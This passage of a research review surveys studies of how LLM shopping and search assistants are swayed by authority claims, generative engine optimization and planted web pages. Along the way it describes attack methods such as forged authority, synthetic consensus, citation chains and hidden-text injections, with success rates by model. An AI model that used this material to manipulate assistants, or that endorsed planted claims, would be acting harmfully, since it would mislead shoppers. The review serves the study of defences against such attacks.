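A claim of authority can *backfire* by making a model hold more firmly to its original view. Qi and Lerman report no consistent backfire in their main results. Their appendix describes backfire on the absolute claims, where agreement fell further as the source became more prestigious. But the models had mostly agreed with those claims and the counterclaims argued against them, so falling agreement usually means that the persuasion worked. By the paper's measure, only five of the 48 averages for a model and a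 claim are negative, and the lowest is −0.16. The experiments on web addresses and on product descriptions provide clearer cases.

### Awards and best-seller labels

An assistant that recommends something usually has to choose between several plausible options. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models make this choice with research papers, products and job applicants. The best option was only slightly better than the rest. In the shopping test, for example, it met all the customer's requirements, while the others each missed one. The researchers then added praise to one of the weaker options.

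Praise for papers, which included being a finalist for a "Best Paper Award" and coming from a famous laboratory, reduced the share of correct choices from 95% to 57% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 94% to 84% for GPT-4o. For products, labels such as "#1 Best Seller" and "Amazon's Choice" lowered that share by 18.5 to 24.5 points for the four main models. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 first chose a frying pan for its three-layer construction, then switched to a rival pan once it carried the labels and cited them as a reason.

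Claims of authority matter most in close decisions. When the best job applicant met one more criterion than the others, an endorsement for a weaker applicant lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points. When the best applicant met two more, the endorsement had no harmful effect.

Tang and colleagues then added a warning to GPT-4o's instructions, telling the model to resist popular opinion, expert claims and prestige, and to judge options on their actual qualities. The table gives the accuracy lost to each kind of praise, in percentage points.

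| Praise added to a weaker option | Loss without warning | Loss with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Papers: awards and famous laboratories | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Papers: popularity online | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Products: a prestigious brand | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Products: best-seller labels | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| Applicants: endorsement by an authority | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Applicants: prestigious background | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The warning prevented between 44% and 90% of the loss. It worked better than most of the earlier instructions to ignore a source, perhaps because it also specified what to consider instead. It had the advantage of naming the biases being tested. It also included the instruction "Check the facts yourself", which a model given only the five descriptions cannot follow.

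A real award can be good evidence of quality. In this test the praise always supported a worse option, so a model that ignored every award would have done well. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the warning makes a model ignore awards that should count.

They also retrained two smaller models on 50 examples with explanations of why the praise was irrelevant. One of them, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, lost 12.7 points to endorsements of weaker applicants before retraining and 5.3 points after.

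### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) estimated the monetary value of a seller's claim in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They added one sentence to one of two closely matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase is the value of the sentence. These are the results for headphones, as a percentage of the original price.

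| Model | "Recommended by audio experts." | "#1 best-selling" with 100,000 customers | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.0% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.6% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

At equal prices, all of these models chose the expert-recommended headphones at least 75% of the time. On $130 headphones, GPT-4o would pay about $26 more for the recommended pair, while Claude Sonnet would pay only about $2 more.

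Vague praise was worth little. For GPT-4o, "A popular choice" added 0.7% and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" added 1.3%, while a claim to be the best-selling model with over 10,000 customers added 12.9%. Recommendations also had to come from experts in the relevant field. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for one from suitable experts. Jev, a model that outputs choice probabilities instead of text, never chose the coffee machine with the irrelevant recommendation in 144 trials at equal prices.

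Exaggeration can also be counterproductive. Chu and Hou found that invented skincare brands often beat a real one by citing a made-up clinical trial, and they also varied the strength of such claims. The table shows how often the invented brand won. Without any claim, it won about 4% of the time.

| Model | Subtle claim | Moderate claim | Aggressive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 13.8% | 55.0% | 8.8% |
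| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 68.8% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 99.3% | 100% |

Adding customer testimonials to the moderate claim reduced the invented brand's success rate with Claude from 55.0% to 21.2%, but raised it to 91.2% with GPT-4o-mini. A company therefore can't write one description that works best on every assistant.

In most of these tests, only one option was praised, but on the real web nearly every company praises itself. Chu and Hou tested a real brand alongside nine invented ones. The real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8% when one invented brand made an authority claim, but recovered to 93.8% when all nine did.

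### From test questions to "trusted partner of"

The exam and trivia results could understate the effect of a claim like Pellworth's. In those tests, the model could often answer correctly on its own but switched to a wrong answer. It would probably have no memorized information about Pellworth's relationship with the National Ceramics Museum to weigh against the claim. Results from two Gemini models offer some support for this. Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never followed a wrong source on trivia, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 38 points when choosing between papers, a task with no memorized answer.

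Other differences suggest the opposite. The notes in the trivia test stated the answer outright, while "trusted partner of" only hints that a kiln is worth buying. The physicians and verified sources also had nothing to gain, whereas Pellworth does. The product tests are closer to Pellworth's case, because a seller could write every sentence in them. But "Recommended by audio experts" reads like a third-party endorsement, and the prompts did not point out that the seller had written it, so these tests do not show whether a model discounts praise when it can see that the seller wrote it.

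The web-address test involves self-description, but the task was to look for deception. A model that treats "official" as a warning sign when screening for fraud could treat the same word as a recommendation when helping someone shop.

Of the four kinds of status claim on Pellworth's website, claims of rank have the most direct evidence of an effect, which comes from the experiments on best-seller claims. There is some evidence for awards, but Tang and colleagues mixed award lines with famous affiliations, so the effect of an award alone is unclear. The tests of "official" and "certified" covered those words only in web addresses. None of these experiments isolated a claim of partnership.

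Buecheler and colleagues' method could fill that gap with little change, and their code is public. A researcher would need one product description with "Official partner of the National Ceramics Museum", a second in which the museum itself announces the partnership, and a third with a neutral sentence of the same length. The difference in price between the first two would show how much a model's judgment depends on whether the claim comes from the company or the museum.

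## Generative engine optimization and how its effects are measured

The experiments described so far gave a model a claim directly. Pellworth can only edit web pages and hope that an assistant finds them, cites them and repeats what they say. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means changing web content so that AI answers cite, mention or favor it more. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *GEO*, where they use "generative engine" for any system that searches for documents and writes an answer from them.

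### From a question to a cited answer

When a potter asks an assistant to suggest a kiln for a small studio, the assistant may search the web. If it does, software ranks the results and passes the top few pages to a model, which writes the answer and attaches citations to its sentences.

Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 studies of GEO in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and argues that a page can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. The search may return a page that the answer doesn't cite. The answer may also cite a page without using its facts, or use its facts and get them wrong.

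For citation, the chances multiply:

P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

Suppose an assistant runs a search for every kiln question, retrieves Pellworth's page 10% of the time and cites it in 20% of those cases. The page is then cited in 2% of answers. If a rewrite raises the citation rate after retrieval from 20% to 28%, the page is cited in 2.8% of answers. But if the new wording also matches fewer searches and retrieval falls to 7%, the share drops back to about 2%. Martinez found that rewriting a page to win citations can make search engines less likely to retrieve it.

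Most GEO experiments leave out the first two factors. Researchers give the model a fixed set of pages, change one of them, and see how the answer differs, so their results apply only to pages that a search has already found.

### The original study

Aggarwal and colleagues built a test called GEO-bench from 10,000 questions, including real Google and Bing searches, Oxford essay questions and requests from a Reddit forum. For each question, they collected the text of the top five Google results, and GPT-3.5 wrote five answers from those pages. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, and compared the results on 1,000 test questions.

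An ordinary search page has a ranking, so a site's visibility is its position in the list. A generative engine blends its sources, so Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer cites a page and how early those sentences come:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position of sentence / number of sentences)) / total words in answer

The sum covers the sentences that cite the page. If a sentence cites two pages, each is credited with half of the sentence's words. The researchers then scale the scores so that those for all the pages used in an answer add up to 100%.

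An answer might have four sentences of 20 words each. The first cites Pellworth, the middle two cite a pottery magazine, and the last cites Marlock. The weights for the four positions are 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37, which add up to 2.23. Pellworth's share is 0.78 / 2.23, or 35%. Marlock's is 0.37 / 2.23, or 17%, although its sentence is as long as Pellworth's. The magazine has the remaining 48%.

With five pages per answer, an average page has a share of about 20%. The next table shows how each kind of rewriting affected the chosen page. The last column is a separate score from GPT-3.5, based on factors such as how relevant and influential the citation seemed and how likely a user was to click on it. The researchers rescaled this score to match the first column.

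| Change to the page | Visibility | Relative change | GPT-3.5's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | | 19.3 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | +41% | 24.7 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | +31% | 23.7 |
| More fluent writing | 24.7 | +28% | 21.9 |
| Added citations of sources | 24.6 | +27% | 21.9 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | +18% | 21.4 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | +14% | 20.5 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% | 22.9 |
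| Unusual words | 20.5 | +6% | 20.4 |
| Extra keywords | 17.7 | −8% | 20.2 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 40%" comes from the row for quotations. An authoritative, persuasive tone added only two points, which Aggarwal and colleagues do not consider a significant improvement. They had expected more, since models are trained to follow instructions. But that tone had the third-highest score in the last column, above added citations. It seems to have raised the scores GPT-3.5 gave as a judge more than it changed what GPT-3.5 wrote.

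The researchers also tried some of the methods on Perplexity, a commercial engine, in a smaller test with 200 questions. They uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them. Adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1, and adding statistics raised it to 26.2.

The 40% figure describes an increase in a page's share of the answer when GPT-3.5 had already been given the page. The study did not measure retrieval, clicks or sales. According to Martinez, marketers often present the figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

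### Smaller gains on newer models

Two later papers compared the original edits with their own methods. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with pages from a different web collection. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. All figures below are visibility scores on GEO-bench questions.

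| Change to the page | GPT-3.5 (original) | Gemini | gpt-oss | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| Added citations of sources | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The relative gain from quotations fell from 41% to between 10% and 19%, but quotations still did better than an authoritative tone on every model. Statistics and citations did better than an authoritative tone on three of the four models. On Gemini, an authoritative tone did better than both, and adding statistics made almost no difference.

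Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from similar edits in *C-SEO Bench*. They tested the edits on more than 1,900 queries about retail products, video games, books, news, debates and general web topics, and measured how early the answer cited the edited page. Only 3 of 54 combinations of edit and subject produced a significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

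For retail products, rewriting a page in an authoritative tone moved it up by an average of 0.11 places. The most effective edit, adding a generated summary at the top of the page, moved it up by 0.36 places. Putting the page first in the model's input without changing its text moved it up by 2.77 places. Adding statistics to pages about debates moved them down by 0.80 places.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the original study to the different measures, and an answer can indeed devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. They also say that the original position-adjusted scores generally decreased, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in those scores for eight of the nine edits. The studies also differed in models and subjects, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

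### Learning what an engine prefers

The original nine edits were guesses about what might make a page more visible in a model's answers. Wu and colleagues built a system, AutoGEO, that infers this from the engine's answers. For each question, it takes the two pages whose visibility differs most and prompts a language model to explain why the engine used one more than the other. It combines tens of thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively. Another model then rewrites pages to follow the rules.

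On the Gemini engine, this raised the rewritten page's visibility from 19.4 to 34.9 on GEO-bench, from 18.3 to 34.1 on shopping questions and from 20.2 to 43.8 on research questions. A smaller version, which costs less than 1% as much to run, raised visibility less, but still more than any of the original edits did.

The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude were similar, overlapping by 79% to 84% on the research questions. They varied more by subject. The shopping rules overlapped by only 35% to 40% with those for the two general collections, and put more weight on practical guidance, such as clear recommendations.

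AutoGEO is meant to be "cooperative", meaning that a rewrite should help the page without making the answer worse for the reader, so Wu and colleagues also scored the answers. On the Gemini engine, answers to research questions covered 42.4% of the key points in a reference answer, up from 40.3%, and scored slightly higher for clarity and insight. For comparison, the researchers tested hidden instructions that tell the model to favor a page. These raised visibility less and lowered both of those scores.

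The results for Claude 3 Haiku were worse. Precision, one of two measures of how faithful an answer is to its sources, fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on research questions and from 83.5 to 78.8 on GEO-bench. The paper's conclusion that AutoGEO maintains usefulness is therefore too broad.

These checks also don't show whether a page is true. The smaller version of AutoGEO earns a reward for keeping the original page's meaning. If Pellworth falsely claims on its page that it won the Golden Hearth Prize, a rewrite that repeats the claim can still earn this reward.

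### Two pages competing for one citation

An answer may cite only one of the pages it draws on. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) studied how pages compete for that citation. They gave six models two versions of a product review that differed in one respect, and recorded which version the answer cited first. They tested 18 such differences in 252,000 trials. They replaced brand and publisher names with invented ones and showed each pair in both orders, except when testing the effect of order itself. All three researchers work at Sprinklr, a software company that has tried out the resulting checklist internally.

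The table gives the odds in favor of the first version in each row. Odds of 2 mean that the model cites that version first in two out of three cases. Odds in the thousands mean that the model almost always cites it first, and the exact number has little meaning.

| Comparison | Lowest odds among the six models | Highest odds | Models with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the list or second | 1,795 | Over 10,000 | All 6 |
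| Price given or missing | 6.3 | Over 10,000 | All 6 |
| Claims with evidence or without | 2.1 | Over 10,000 | At least 4 |
| Confident wording or hedged | 2.7 | 754 | At least 4 |
| Neutral tone or promotional | 1.3 | 362 | 2 or 3 |

Relevance to the question and a recent date also had large effects on every model. Formatting had almost none.

The last two rows separate certainty from enthusiasm, either of which might count as "sounding authoritative". Certainty helped, but the hedged versions it was compared with were extreme. One said that a vacuum cleaner "might possibly deliver cleaning", which few companies would write about their own product. Enthusiasm did not help on any of the models and hurt on some. Pellworth would do better to state its maximum firing temperature plainly than to call its kilns extraordinary.

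Vishwakarma and colleagues deliberately limited the choice to two nearly identical texts and kept brand recognition out of the test. Real engines retrieve more than two pages, and their models recognize famous brands, so the odds probably overstate the effect the same edit would have among ten different texts.

### Changing the order of recommendations

Shoppers often see a ranked list of products, and its order can matter more than the citations. For *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected Amazon search results for products in 15 categories and had four models turn each set of ten results into recommendations. The models mostly kept Amazon's order, and the last search result never reached their top five.

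The researchers then developed a method called CORE, which adds text to that last product's description and revises the text based on the model's responses. With the best type of text, the product reached the top five in 91.4% of cases and first place in 80.3%, though its quality had not changed.

One type of added text is model-written but reads like a customer's account of buying the item and comparing it with others. Twenty people judged samples and suspected manipulation in 18.4% of descriptions with this text, compared with 12.0% of unaltered ones, so most readers would probably not notice it.

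Puerto and colleagues found that rewriting did very little, but they tested general improvements that any writer could make without knowing the question. CORE tailors its text to one model, one request and one set of competitors, and it can try again when an attempt fails. Pellworth would not know which rivals an assistant would retrieve, or in what order, so the 80.3% is better read as a measure of how easily added text can influence these models than as a forecast for a live website.

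The project's web page at the University of Illinois links to TopCited.AI, a commercial GEO platform that grew out of the lab's work. The researchers may therefore have an interest in showing that the method works, as may several others in this field.

### Measuring real assistants

Controlled experiments can show that an edit caused a change, but they leave out most of the context of a real answer. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) reports what five assistants said about 102 brands in about 102,000 answers between March and May 2026. Kumar works for Ranqo, which sells this kind of tracking and advice on improving the results.

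The main measure was how often a brand appeared in answers to questions that did not name it, such as a request for the best running shoes. In the first round of questions, household names appeared in 73% of answers, established mid-sized brands in 44% and small brands in 11%. Kumar sorted the brands partly by whether they had Wikipedia articles and press coverage, so the groups differ both in size and in how much others have written about them.

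In answers that mentioned a tracked brand, only 2.9% of the citations led to that brand's own site. About 75% led to other companies' sites. Ranked "best of" lists on all kinds of sites made up 21% of the citations. If the same holds for kilns, Pellworth cannot edit most of the pages that shape what assistants say about it.

Results for a single assistant can be misleading. For the same questions, one brand's mention rate rose from 37% to 62% on Perplexity over five weeks but fell from 45% to 20% on ChatGPT. An owner who had edited the site that month and checked only Perplexity would have credited the edit for the rise. Martinez describes a study of four engines in which the sources cited for the same question overlapped by only about 34% to 42% from one day to the next. He recommends repeated measurements with a comparison group.

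Kumar's study has no such group. Few of the brands tried to change anything during those months, and the paper leaves it to a future randomized trial to test whether Ranqo's advice works. Martinez likewise found that no technique in the 45 studies had been shown to have a lasting effect, across several engines, on how often a search finds a page or on what users do afterwards.

### When every competitor does the same

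Gains measured for one page may disappear once competing pages are changed in the same way. Visibility scores are shares that add up to 100%, so when adding quotations raised one page's score from 19.3% to 27.2%, the other four lost an average of about two points. If all five pages are rewritten, their average share is still 20%.

Puerto and colleagues tested this by applying the same edit to a growing number of competing pages. The first pages to be edited gained places, but the average gain shrank steadily and approached zero when every page had the edit.

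Aggarwal and colleagues had already rewritten all five pages at once. When every page added citations of sources, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the top page lost 30.3%. They drew a more hopeful conclusion, suggesting that GEO could help small businesses compete with large ones. The two changes can be equal in absolute terms. For example, a rise from 8% to 17% is as large as a fall from 30% to 21%. Whether the new distribution is fairer depends on why the top page ranked first, since it might belong to a dominant retailer or to an independent laboratory that tests kilns.

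A company can also choose its edits based on what its rivals have done. Sourirajan and colleagues at the bank Capital One trained a model that reads all five pages and picks a combination from 15 possible edits. When no rivals rewrote their pages, it raised visibility on gpt-oss from 20.0 to 32.6, compared with 27.2 for AutoGEO. When they simulated rivals rewriting up to four of the five pages, visibility fell more slowly than with the other methods, but the model only helps while rivals don't have the same tool.

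The objection is sound for an industry as a whole, but it gives Pellworth no reason to stop. If Marlock rewrites its pages and Pellworth does not, Pellworth loses part of its share. If both do, both may pay for work that leaves them where they started. Jin and colleagues found something close to this when they added text to three competing products at once. The original search order mattered again. The review-style text put its product first more than 70% of the time when that product was already at the top of the list, and less often when it started lower.

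Readers may still benefit when no company gains an advantage over the others. The assistant can write a better answer if all five kiln makers add their prices and test results, but it will write a worse one if they all add invented reviews. The visibility scores could be identical in both cases.

### Being cited and being believed

The visibility formula counts words and ignores what they say. Consider two sentences that an assistant might write:

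- "Pellworth is Europe's leading maker of studio kilns."
- "Pellworth calls itself Europe's leading maker, but independent sources do not confirm this."

If two sentences cite Pellworth's page and appear in the same position, the longer one earns Pellworth more visibility. A company could therefore raise its score while assistants grew more doubtful of its claims.

Martinez cites a 2023 test of four commercial engines by Liu and colleagues, in which only 74.5% of citations supported the sentences they were attached to. In Kumar's data, whether an assistant named a brand was fairly stable from one run to the next, but whether it described the brand favorably changed about 6.7 times as often.

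Defenders of visibility measures can answer that visibility and belief are related in practice. An assistant that never retrieves Pellworth's page cannot repeat its claims, and a customer who has never heard of Pellworth cannot buy its kilns. First place in a ranked list of recommendations is an endorsement, so CORE measures something closer to belief than a word count does. This argument is reasonable for shopping but weaker for claims of status, because an assistant can rank a kiln first for its price without mentioning the prize its maker claims to have won.

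Martinez suggests a more direct test by generating the answer with and without the page and comparing the facts. For Pellworth, a researcher would count how often the assistant calls the firm Europe's leading maker without attribution, how often it attributes the claim to Pellworth, and how often it rejects or omits the claim. Researchers who plant false pages in search results measure endorsement in roughly this way, but the main GEO studies do not.

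### Real evidence and its appearance

Advice based on this research usually recommends adding evidence, and some edits do give readers new information. If Pellworth publishes a laboratory's measurements of its kilns and links to the report, a buyer can check them, whereas calling the kilns "proven" and "trusted by professionals" gives the buyer nothing more to check.

In Aggarwal and colleagues' study, a language model edited the pages, and the procedure did not strictly require the statistics or references it added to be true. The study's "statistics" and "citations" are therefore passages that look like statistics and citations, whether or not they are accurate. For example, the model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots in the workforce. The source of that number is unclear, but the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

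The same is true of *What Gets Cited*. Its pages with evidence mentioned tests and certifications that the models could not verify, for products with invented names. The review-style text in CORE goes further by imitating the experience of a customer who does not exist.

Where adding evidence has a larger effect than adopting an authoritative tone, the difference shows that models respond more to specific, quotable text than to confident phrasing. It does not show that they can tell good evidence from bad. A dishonest company can write the same sentence about a laboratory result as an honest one without paying for the test.

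False prices and specifications are harder to sustain than a claim like "Europe's leading maker," which customers can't check by buying the product. Customers see at checkout whether the price in the answer was right, and they will return a kiln that can't reach its advertised temperature.

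## When search agents turn planted pages into recommendations

In March 2026, Chinese television investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it online. Several chatbots then listed the Apollo-9 among their top choices when asked for a health-tracking bracelet. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* as an example of a wholly fabricated reputation.

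The fake Apollo-9 pages achieved *endorsement* as well as visibility. An answer endorses a product when it recommends it or repeats a claim about it as true. A single broadcast can't show how often endorsement happens or what kind of page causes it, so researchers have planted pages in controlled copies of search results.

### Planting pages among real results

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a test called SearchGEO from 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they invented something to promote. One question asks about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and the planted pages describe a made-up product, GlucoBalance Pro, as clinically proven to manage blood sugar.

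The researchers saved real Google results for each question and placed a program between the model and the search engine. When the model searched, the program returned up to ten results, with the first one or the first three replaced by planted pages. The model could search again before answering. If a later search differed enough from the saved searches, the program passed it to the live search engine, which returned no planted pages.

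GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages to match the real results in depth and credibility. People then edited out patterns that could reveal the pages were planted and replaced any invented brand name that belonged to a real product.

Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once without planted pages and once under each of six attacks, giving 308 answers per model, 264 of them with planted pages. A judge model classified whether each answer endorsed the planted product, counting recommendations with caveats such as "consult a professional" as endorsements. None of the 572 answers without planted pages endorsed an invented product.

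### Five kinds of manipulation

The six attacks cover five kinds of manipulation, because Chen and colleagues tested hidden text in two versions:

- **Hidden text:** The page looks normal to a person, but its code contains promotional text that software may read.
- **Misleading summary:** The short description in the search results praises the product, but the page itself never mentions it.
- **Forged authority:** One page appears to come from an institution or expert, such as a systematic review in an invented medical journal.
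- **Synthetic consensus:** Three pages of different types, such as an institute's report, a forum thread and a news article, make the same recommendation without mentioning each other.
- **Citation chain:** An authoritative-looking page makes a claim, a review cites that page, and a forum post cites both.

Hidden text succeeded in 0.3% of cases when it gave the model an order and in 2.4% when it presented a made-up finding. Misleading summaries succeeded in 1.2%. The other three kinds, which imitate signs of trustworthiness, succeeded much more often. The table shows how often seven of the models endorsed the planted product.

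| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
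| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 models | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The "all attacks" column understates the danger from a competent attacker because it includes the kinds that almost never work. Forged authority was also at a disadvantage, since it used one planted page while the last two kinds used three.

Pellworth could build a citation chain by setting up a "European Kiln Institute" that ranks its kilns first, a review site that cites the institute, and a forum account that cites both. The chain's chance of success would depend on the subject. Across all 13 models, citation chains succeeded in 65.7% of cases for consumer technology but 18.2% for finance.

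The two most resistant models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, which suggests it relied more on what it had learned in training.

### Repeated pages and pages that seem to agree

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. With synthetic consensus, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. When they instead repeated one institutional page two or three times, the rate stayed about the same. Extra copies displace as many real results as extra distinct pages do, so having fewer competing results does not explain the rise.

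Three distinct pages differ from three copies in both their apparent publishers and their text, and SearchGEO did not test these separately. An experiment on forecasting suggests that the text may matter more. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted fabricated news articles in a collection that three forecasting systems searched. In one system, a single article pushed 56% of the eligible forecasts past the 50% mark, and ten articles pushed 89%. (Five neutral articles on the same topic pushed 30%, so part of the effect came from adding any relevant text.) Changing the source named on the same five articles barely changed the average shift, which was 21.5 percentage points for major news agencies, 21.2 for obscure websites and 21.4 for outlets common in the collection. However, these were small models making forecasts, and the publisher may influence larger models more.

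SearchGEO's result for copies seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that two identical tables from one social media user could outweigh a government table, but the tasks differed. Schuster's models had to choose between two answers with no other information, so even a duplicate could affect their choice. A search agent can recommend any number of real products, and a second copy of a page gives it no new reason to prefer an unknown product, whereas a second, different review appears to. The models also differed, and nobody has compared copies with distinct pages on both tasks using the same model.

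In both experiments, models gave weight to support that was not independent. In synthetic consensus, one attacker is behind all three pages. *EcoGEO (2026)* treats such a coordinated group of pages as the unit to optimize, instead of the single page. This is why some researchers want search systems to check whether sources are independent.

### Answers that shift without an endorsement

A planted page can influence an answer that does not recommend the product. To measure this, a judge model scored each answer from 0 (it matches a reference answer based on authoritative sources) to 1 (it fully adopts the attacker's claim). A neutral mention of the product scores about 0.25. The effect of the planted pages is

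shift = score with planted pages − score without them

Chen and colleagues call a shift of 0.3 or more a *silent shift* if the answer did not endorse the product. Among unsuccessful cases, this happened in 15.0% of those with citation chains, 9.6% of those with forged authority and 8.8% of those with synthetic consensus.

Some of these shifts may be due to chance. Hidden text and misleading summaries hardly ever worked, yet 2.5% to 2.7% of their failures also counted as silent shifts. That may be roughly how often an answer changes this much from one run to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 3.0%, so there is little sign that planted pages influenced it even indirectly.

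Asking a model to review its own answer may not reveal the problem. When attacks on technology questions succeeded, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that did not know about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30.

### Why the most resistant model can change

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found almost the opposite ranking of models. For each of 225 real products and services, they collected ten web pages and, in the top three, replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one, changing nothing else. Twelve models then made recommendations from these pages without searching further.

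Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand in 13.3% of cases, the lowest rate of any model here, although it was the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the brand in 49.8% of cases. Most of the pages were in Chinese, but language is probably not the main reason for these results, because eight of the 12 models had similar rates in a smaller English test.

The type of page may explain more. SearchGEO's planted pages were entirely synthetic, while Luo and Chen's were genuine apart from the brand name. When Luo and Chen replaced whole pages with synthetic reviews in another test, 11 of the 12 models recommended the invented brand more often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it less often. It may be good at detecting fabricated pages and have had much less to detect when only the name was false. Its 0.0% on SearchGEO's pages therefore doesn't show that it resists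 planted claims in general.

Knowledge of the real market also made models less likely to recommend invented brands. They did so in 22.8% of cases for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants. Rates tended to be lower in categories where the models named the same real brands when given no web pages. The rate for a niche market such as studio kilns, where a model knows few brands, could be closer to that for restaurants than for phones.

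Models sometimes added their own praise. When Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented screen protector, they made claims about its reputation and testing that appeared in none of the altered pages.

### Results on newer models

SearchGEO's models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Bi and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, by presenting a false claim about an invented brand in three ways. The first was a plain assertion, typically in a personal or community post. The second placed the claim in a buying guide, ranking or review. The third added apparent proof, such as ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback. The agents searched a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones.

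The table shows how often three of the agents endorsed an invented brand after seeing it. The second figure in each cell is the rate when the agent's instructions included a warning about such manipulation.

| Model | Plain assertion | Guide or review | Apparent proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
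| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |

Bi and colleagues counted weaker endorsements, such as "worth considering", and left out cases in which the agent never saw the invented brand, so these rates don't show that Claude models became easier to fool after Sonnet 4.6. But the problem clearly persists in newer models. The most effective pages against Claude Opus 4.8 were the kind that resembles Pellworth's own boasts about certifications and awards.

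The two studies found opposite effects from letting a model reason before it answers. In Luo and Chen's test, reasoning made two small models more likely to recommend the invented brand, by 18 and 9 percentage points. In Bi and colleagues' test, it made two other models less likely to do so, by 9 to 20 points. The difference may be because Bi and colleagues' agents could look for more evidence, while Luo and Chen's models could only think longer about the pages they had.

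### Recognizing a fake page and still using it

An earlier test, *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), covered a wider range of harms. Its 300 cases included promotion, misinformation, bias, harmful advice and hidden instructions. *SafeSearch* tested 17 models by adding one unreliable page to five real search results.

The worst result was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini when the system ran one search and gave the model the results. The rate fell to 77.8% when the same model could run its own searches, and to 57.4% in a system that planned its research over several rounds. The best result was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers kept only cases in which the unreliable page had already misled a small model, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants go wrong in normal use.

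A reminder that some websites might be unreliable had little effect. Using GPT-4.1-mini to remove suspicious pages before the agent saw them cut the success rate by about half. The same model could therefore identify many unreliable pages when that was its only task, but often relied on them when answering a question.

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads (2026)* reports that most models, when asked directly about an invented concept used to promote a product, called the concept fake in 62% to 95% of trials. The same material still changed how they ranked products. Similarly, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models only partly used their own ratings of news sites.

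### What a warning can do

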